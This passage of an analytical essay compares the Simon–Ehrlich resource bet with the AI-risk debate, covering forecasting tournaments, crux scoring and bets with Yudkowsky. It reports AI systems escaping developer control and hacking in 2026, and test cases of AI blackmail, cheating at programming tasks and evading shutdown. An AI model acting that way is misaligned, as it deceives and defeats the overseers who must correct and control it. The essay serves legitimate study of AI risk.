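| A pandemic (2019) | Tens of millions of deaths in a short time | Covid-19 began within a year and killed at least 7 million |

None of these dangers ended civilisation, so every warning looks false if that is the only test, but all the dangers except the famine were real. Lewis counts the pandemic warning as a false alarm because CSIS puts the death toll at 7 million rather than tens of millions, but anyone who had prepared for a pandemic in 2019 would have been glad of it. Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that the normal operation of industry solved the pollution problem, but adds that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory. These six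 cases are also not a fair sample, because nobody has a complete record that includes forgotten warnings and disasters that nobody foresaw.

Even a record with no true warnings would prove less than it seems to. Landau-Taylor describes seven earlier fears: air war, nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming. Suppose that each independently had a 50 per cent chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all seven would be

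0.5⁷ = 0.008

or less than 1 per cent, so people who thought the dangers were that great were almost certainly wrong. But if each had a 10 per cent chance, the figure would be

0.9⁷ = 0.48

Survival would then be about as likely as not. The record is strong evidence against anyone who habitually predicts doom with near certainty, but little evidence against the median expert, who gives a 10 per cent chance of a smaller catastrophe if progress is rapid.

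The record of past warnings is even weaker evidence about human extinction. If a warning of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so survivors will always find that such warnings have failed. This doesn't excuse Ehrlich, because most people would have survived the famines he predicted and could have seen that he was right.

### Yudkowsky's own record

Yudkowsky's forecasts are better evidence about his judgement than Ehrlich's forecasts are. Ben Garfinkel collected several of Yudkowsky's in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), after Yudkowsky had begun writing as though catastrophe were virtually certain.

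In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected machines that could build things atom by atom to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to cause human extinction. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI more capable than humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that could improve itself, with little computing power and little warning to the rest of the world. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. His error about computing power matters to the argument about risk because a project that needs huge data centres is easier to notice and regulate.

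Garfinkel admits that he picked the worst examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He also counts weak arguments as failures, and researchers disagree about how weak they were. He thinks people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has studied the subject for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

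Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that people who do original work will have mixed records. People who make few bold claims have few failures for a critic to list, so Garfinkel's method makes cautious thinkers look better than original ones. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for this and still give his general outlook a lot of weight. He added that effective altruists, who try to find the best ways of doing good, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views. This last point is weak, because many of them had learned about the subject from Yudkowsky or from people he influenced.

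Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that the exact probability matters to anyone deciding how to spend money. Preventing extinction by a pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case out of 10,000 if the chance of extinction from AI is 99.99 per cent, but in half of all cases if that chance is 50 per cent. Ngo replied that real decisions depend on many linked judgements, so nobody should copy a single number from an expert without the reasons behind it.

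Garfinkel and Ngo are partly answering different questions. A person can be very good at noticing a problem and poor at estimating how likely or how close it is. Ehrlich was right that carbon dioxide would matter, but the dates he predicted for famine were badly wrong. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to consider his arguments, but his near certainty deserves much less weight.

### What the two disputes have in common

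Both disputes are largely about whether people will respond in time. Simon relied on rising prices to prompt people to find substitutes. In the AI dispute, smaller accidents would have to prompt research and regulation before a larger one happened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether warning events would lead governments to act before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, so most of them expect some kind of warning.

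A warning helps to settle the dispute only if both sides recognise it as one, and in 2026 they did not. Several AI systems appeared to escape their developers' control and went on hacking sprees. Some people took this as a sign of what more capable systems would do. The commentary in the Los Angeles Times instead blamed the developers, who had encouraged the behaviour and stopped paying attention. Both readings fit the incidents, much as a fall in metal prices fitted both views of scarcity. Each side can also dismiss future evidence against its view. Sceptics can attribute any accident to human carelessness, and those who fear extinction can say that a decade without one proves nothing.

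Forecasters in both disputes have also given dates without fully committing to them. World3's modellers said that their simulations were not predictions. After *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, was criticised, its forecasters explained that 2027 was only their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor complains in *Palladium* that such qualifications keep careful forecasters from ever being publicly wrong. But a median can be tested, and the *AI 2027* forecasts will look poor if human-level AI has not arrived by the late 2030s.

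Overconfidence appears on both sides of each dispute. Lewis writes for CSIS that the question about people who warn of extinction is "not whether they are right, since they are not", then discusses their motives. Simon was just as sure that resources were infinite.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Economists could test Simon's and Ehrlich's claims against more than a century of prices, though that provided only about ten independent decades. Nobody has a comparable series for loss of control over AI. Some harms are recorded, such as losses from cybercrime, which the FBI put at nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. But criminals' use of AI for fraud is weak evidence about whether an AI would act against its developers.

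The substitution view also relied on people being able to try again when a substitute failed, which would be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Palladium describes Yudkowsky as believing that researchers must solve the control problem completely on the first attempt. If he is right, the trial and error that Simon admired would fail here, but much of Simon's argument still applies if early systems fail in small and survivable ways.

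Another problem with applying Simon's optimism to AI is that he trusted human intelligence to overcome natural limits, which have no goals of their own. A capable AI with conflicting goals might anticipate countermeasures and work around them. The more a person credits intelligence with solving past problems, the more reason they have to worry about an intelligence they don't control. They also have more reason to want one they do control, since Simon thought more minds would mean more solutions.

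AI also changes much faster than mines or populations. The research organisation METR measures the software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time at tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Forecasters therefore get results within months, while Ehrlich and Simon waited ten years. But governments and researchers also have less time to respond.

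Another difference is that the resource dispute ran largely between disciplines, whereas many people on both sides of the AI dispute work in the same field. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Average agreement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI was 2.93 on a five-point scale among academics, 2.71 among industry professionals and 1.29 among safety researchers. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme to which Field belonged, so their average is very rough.

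Field also found that the experts least worried about AI knew the least about the ideas behind the worry. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. Field suggests that better explanation would help. It might, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, and the survey can't separate the two effects. Safety researchers knew slightly less about some standard machine learning methods, so each group can accuse the other of ignorance, as Ehrlich and the economists did.

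Many of the people who warn about AI also help build it. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times. Ehrlich, by contrast, had no stake in a company causing the famines he predicted. Hubinger's position makes his warning harder to interpret. He knows the technology well and is speaking against a product his employer sells, but a company may also gain if people think its product is immensely powerful.

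### Which conclusions carry over

Ehrlich's error is a good reason to check how any AI forecast accounts for people's responses, and to distrust claims of near certainty, but it doesn't justify putting the risk close to zero, because a record of failed warnings is compatible with a one in ten chance of disaster. Noahpinion concludes that there is no general method for telling sober warnings from panics, but suggests being wary of people who attach a ready-made solution to their warning. That rule would have helped with Ehrlich's proposals for compulsion. It is also a reason not to treat Yudkowsky's proposed airstrikes as part of the case that AI is dangerous, since a person can accept that AI is dangerous and still reject airstrikes.

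Pessimists Archive is right that acting on a false warning can do great harm, but the amount of harm depends heavily on the action. Forced sterilisation did lasting harm to millions of people, whereas a six-month pause in training would delay the benefits of AI by about six months. Rules that are hard to repeal would do more harm than such a pause.

Recht argues that scientists who want to disagree will never settle a dispute by collecting more data, and the wager between Simon and Ehrlich fits his description. The economists and ecologists who wrote joint papers do not fit it, because they agreed on policy without settling whether growth could continue. The two AI camps could also agree on policy without settling their dispute. In Field's survey, 77 per cent of experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 per cent also thought people overstate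 those risks. Someone who blames the hacking incidents on careless developers has as much reason to want closer supervision of AI systems as someone who blames the systems.

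## Attempts to find evidence that would settle the AI dispute

The closest parallel in the AI dispute to Simon and Ehrlich's contract is a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, though nobody staked money. For eight weeks, 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Their views barely changed, and the answer to the best question they found would close only about a twentieth of the gap between them.

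### The 2023 collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents try to agree beforehand on the evidence that would change each of their views. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, and the other two were experts in a relevant field. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

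The forecasters estimated the chance of an "existential catastrophe", defined as either human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or almost no world economy, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed most of humanity would not count if the survivors recovered.

The sceptics first read essays that make the case for worrying about AI. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, tried to summarise the opponent's view, and suggested cruxes. They also argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

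| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
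| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small fall in the concerned group's estimate. Three of the six members who lowered their forecasts did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Each group could list the other's best arguments roughly as the other would have put them, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Both groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at most mental work this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well people would respond.

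The disagreement reflected different starting points. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the record of more intelligent species wiping out others, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

Scholars in other fields can be stubborn too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34 per cent reported a change in beliefs, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". Scholars who collaborate this way can usually run a study together, whereas the AI forecasters had only each other's arguments to go on.

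### How to score a crux

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and wrote four detailed questions that took about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the risk if it did. The researchers then calculated what the risk estimate should be if the event did not happen.

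A good crux has to be uncertain, and the answer has to matter. The scoring method captures both by measuring how uncertain a person is about catastrophe:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here p is the person's probability of catastrophe. H is zero when p is 0 or 1, and largest when p is a half. The value of information is the amount by which learning the answer should reduce H on average:

VOI = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

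where c is the chance that the event happens, p₁ is the person's estimate of the risk if it does, and p₀ the estimate if it doesn't.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20 per cent. She sees a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 an AI will show it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7 per cent. Her uncertainty, measured as entropy with base-10 logarithms, would fall from 0.2173 to an average of 0.2128. A perfect oracle would remove all of her uncertainty, while learning the answer to this question would remove about 2 per cent, which was a high score in this study.

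A person who is nearly certain has little uncertainty to remove. If she puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, she can see at most a 10 per cent chance of ever raising her estimate to 1 per cent, because the average of her possible future estimates must equal her present one.

### Which questions mattered

The table gives median forecasts for some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't fit together exactly.

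| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Their risk estimate if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Their risk estimate if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
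| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to controlling AI | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The American economy grows by 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. But if all the members of a group wait for one another to change their minds first, none of them will.

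Several popular topics, including faster economic growth and a legal requirement to test AI before release, scored zero for the median person in both groups. Progress in many particular AI skills also made little difference, since a sceptic can accept that AI will write excellent software and still doubt that it will want to kill anyone.

The first question in the table was the best at bringing the groups together. The question is whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation will find all three abilities by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

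| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combined the two chances of a yes into one of about 22 per cent. Weighting the gaps in the last column by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, a reduction of 1.0 point. The researchers report a reduction of 1.2 points, or 5.35 per cent, apparently because they took the percentage from a logarithmic score.

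The gap would narrow only if testers did not find the abilities. If they did, Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more. By Yael's probabilities, the expected gap does not shrink, since the weighted average of 30.5 and 19.4 is 22.9, Yael's starting figure. The expected narrowing comes entirely from Blake's probabilities, because Blake thinks testers are less likely to find the abilities and so expects Yael to end up less worried. A question can therefore be a good crux in this sense even if neither person expects to be persuaded.

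Percentage points also understate how far some sceptics would move. The median sceptic would go from 0.1 to 1 per cent if the answer were yes, a tenfold increase. That is small beside the concerned group's 25 per cent, but it could matter a great deal to policy. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Some questions would push the groups further apart. The worst was whether three of the five safety researchers would halve their estimates. The sceptics thought this very unlikely and would have ignored it anyway, while the concerned group would become more worried if it did not happen. This question increased the expected gap for the median pair by about 10 per cent, which was more than the best question reduced it.

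The institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, invites readers to propose better cruxes but notes that a very good one may not exist, because if answering one question would settle most of a disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

### What has happened since

Most of the questions run until 2030, but the dispute over the hacking incidents of 2026 shows how hard the METR question may be to settle. That question requires AI systems to be able to obtain their own computing power and keep running while people try to stop them. Whether the incidents were a warning or the result of developers' carelessness, they do not establish whether the systems involved could have done this.

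Participants had foreseen part of this problem. One sceptic objected that an AI might have all three abilities "only barely", that the question did not require it to use them outside a test or harm anyone, and that a yes would make people work harder on safeguards. Members of the concerned group also disagreed about what a yes would imply. One would have raised their estimate of the risk by ten percentage points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Others would have worried less because the testers had caught the danger in time.

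The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group gave with what happened in AI.

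| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts did so by less. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But they are far from independent, because one general advance in AI probably explains all four. If they are treated as a single surprise, that surprise is about two and a half times as likely on the experts' forecasts.

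Outside AI, the experts had no advantage. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, which would have helped the experts on AI because AI did advance quickly. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of existing trends.

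The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk. So far, then, short-term accuracy does not show which camp is right about the long run. This is only a first result, since few of the questions were about the things that divide the camps.

The 2030 questions include whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that human-level general AI exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. If he does, the experts' forecast would clearly have been better, but this would not show that such an AI is dangerous, or how governments would respond to early accidents, which divided optimists and pessimists in the institute's 2026 survey.

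Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a faster kind of test, a survey that asks people to predict developments in AI over a single year. About half the questions covered AI's performance on tasks related to AI research, and the rest covered real-world effects such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Respondents tended to expect powerful AI fairly soon and to rate the risk as high, so the survey is better for testing that camp's forecasts than for comparing the two camps.

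### Two bets with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky took one of his clearest positions on AI progress in a late 2021 debate with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher and one of the five people whose opinions the 2023 participants were asked to predict. They disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, with weaker systems transforming the economy before the most dangerous ones arrived. Yudkowsky expected bigger jumps and less warning. Both found it hard to name an event in the next few years about which their predictions clearly differed.

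Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a bet about the mathematics olympiad. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at no more than 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. They staked credibility instead of money. Christiano said that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" if it happened, meaning that an observer should double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour.

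AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky had the better forecast, although he too may have thought it unlikely. An observer who had given the two men's views equal odds should now put Yudkowsky's at

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) = 0.67

That is some evidence about their forecasts for mathematics, but weaker evidence about sudden jumps, because Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier. Progress was faster than Christiano expected but still passed through an intermediate stage, as his general view implied. Both men also thought advanced AI could be very dangerous, so the bet did not test the views of people who fear catastrophe against those of people who don't.

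Bryan Caplan, the economist who recommends betting as a way to discourage careless talk, bet Yudkowsky that people would still be living on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky said he hoped to use Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets to save the world. Because Yudkowsky couldn't collect his winnings if everyone had died, Caplan paid him $100 in advance, in early 2017. If Caplan wins, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

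Paying the pessimist first solves the problem of collection but turns the bet into a loan. Let p be the chance that Yudkowsky never has to repay it because AI has killed everyone, and r the real interest rate he would otherwise pay. Over 13 years, the bet and an ordinary loan cost him the same on average if

2(1 − p) = (1 + r)¹³

At an interest rate of 2 per cent, the bet is a good deal for him if he puts p above 35 per cent. At 4 per cent, p need only be above 17 per cent, and at 5.5 per cent the bet is worth taking even if he puts p at zero. An outsider who knows the terms but not how badly he wants cash therefore can't work out what he believes about AI. With only $100 at stake, he may also have accepted for publicity or fun.

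Raising the stakes would not help much. Caplan would have to trust Yudkowsky to keep enough money to repay him, and someone who expected the world to end would have good reason to spend it. Whatever the stakes, nobody learns the result if Yudkowsky is right, and if everyone is alive in 2030, he can still say that nobody has built the kind of AI he warned about.

### Whether the case for doom can be tested

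Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think this escape is typical. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that current training methods will give AIs strange goals that nobody intended, and that AIs more powerful than humans will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

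Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about weaker systems rather than an example of a murderous superintelligence, but they find none whose failure would count against the theory. They note that millions of people use AI every day and hardly anyone catches it plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would cast suspicion on a colleague who brings cookies to the office, since the cookies might be poisoned. They say the suspicion isn't plausible without specific evidence of a plot.

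The book's supporting material lists bad behaviour by real AIs, including blackmail in a test, cheating at programming tasks and encouraging users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues consider all of this recognisably human, and therefore evidence against alien goals. This answer is weak because people have done almost every harmful thing one can think of, so a theory that AIs have human drives also excludes very little. A superhuman AI with ordinary human selfishness could also be dangerous, even without alien goals.

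A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated opponents who insist on one kind of evidence and ignore arguments of any other kind. The reply is partly fair, because some theoretical arguments are sound. But an argument about machines that don't exist yet can contain an unnoticed mistake, and failed predictions are one of the few ways to find it.

A better reply is that a theory can be tested only against a rival. Those who feared AI made predictions that differed from those of people who thought human-level AI was centuries away, or that AI would always remain a passive tool. They have made few that differ from the predictions of people who also expect powerful, independent AI but think it will be safe. The last group and those who fear AI both expect today's systems to be mostly helpful, so helpfulness can't decide between them. Critics answer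 that the two theories still aren't equally good, because a theory that fits any result is worse than one that rules some out.

Yudkowsky and Soares can treat an AI's bad behaviour as stronger evidence than its good behaviour, but they can't ignore the good behaviour. Suppose their theory gives a 10 per cent chance that a certain test will catch an AI deceiving its developers, and the rival theory gives 1 per cent. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely should raise the probability of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to 91 per cent if the test catches deception, and lower it to 48 per cent if it doesn't. One clean result is therefore weak evidence against the theory, but many independent ones would add up. Someone who counts every failure and ignores every success, as both Ehrlich's and Simon's supporters sometimes did, is using an assumption as an excuse to dismiss evidence.

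Barnett and colleagues rely on a testable prediction that AI will pass through many intermediate stages, in which it can resist control in some situations but not others, and that developers will find and fix problems along the way. As evidence, they cite how much better OpenAI's models became at following instructions from the first GPT to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such fixes to work until an AI is strong enough to win, and then to fail on the only attempt that matters. Nobody can safely test that final case, but Barnett and colleagues should become more worried if fixes stop working on systems of intermediate strength, or if AIs learn to hide bad behaviour from testers. Yudkowsky and Soares should become less worried if fixes keep working as AIs become much harder to shut down.

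### What a useful test needs

These attempts failed to settle the dispute for different reasons.

| Test | Did both sides agree on what to measure? | How different were their forecasts? | When does the result arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | Yes | 8% and 16% | 2025 |
| End of the world | Yes | Very different | Never, if the pessimist is right |
| METR question | Mostly | 1% and 25% | By the end of 2030 |
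| Everyday good behaviour | No | Hardly different | Every day |

Opponents have to choose the indicator and decide what will count before they know the result. For the METR question, for example, they would need to specify how long an AI must survive attempts to shut it down and how much human help it may have. Otherwise each side can interpret a borderline case as it likes, as commentators did with the hacking incidents.

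The forecasts also have to differ clearly. Most of the fifteen trends that Ehrlich and Schneider offered Simon did not meet this condition, because both theories predicted many of them. Negotiation can make this worse. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from a joint project by rival theorists of consciousness, warns that looking for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to testing something peripheral. Some theories may also need auxiliary assumptions to make any prediction, and their supporters then have little confidence in that prediction.

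The METR question helps to distinguish between the two groups' views of AI's abilities. An outsider who gives those views equal odds should move to 96 per cent for the concerned group's view after a yes, and to 43 per cent after a no. She may learn more from the answer than the participants would, because the median concerned forecast after a yes is still 25 per cent and the median sceptic's only 1 per cent. But she would learn only which group understood AI's abilities better, not whether people can keep such an AI under control.

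Finally, the result has to come while people can still use it. An answer in 2030 may be too late if AI advances as fast as the concerned group fears. The two sides could get earlier answers by forecasting how developers and governments will respond to incidents smaller than a catastrophe. For instance, they could agree on which serious loss-of-control incidents would count, and then each state the chance that a developer will have the same kind of failure again within a year of announcing a fix. The less often failures recur, the stronger the case that people learn from small accidents. Developers would supply much of the information, so outsiders would need a way to check it.
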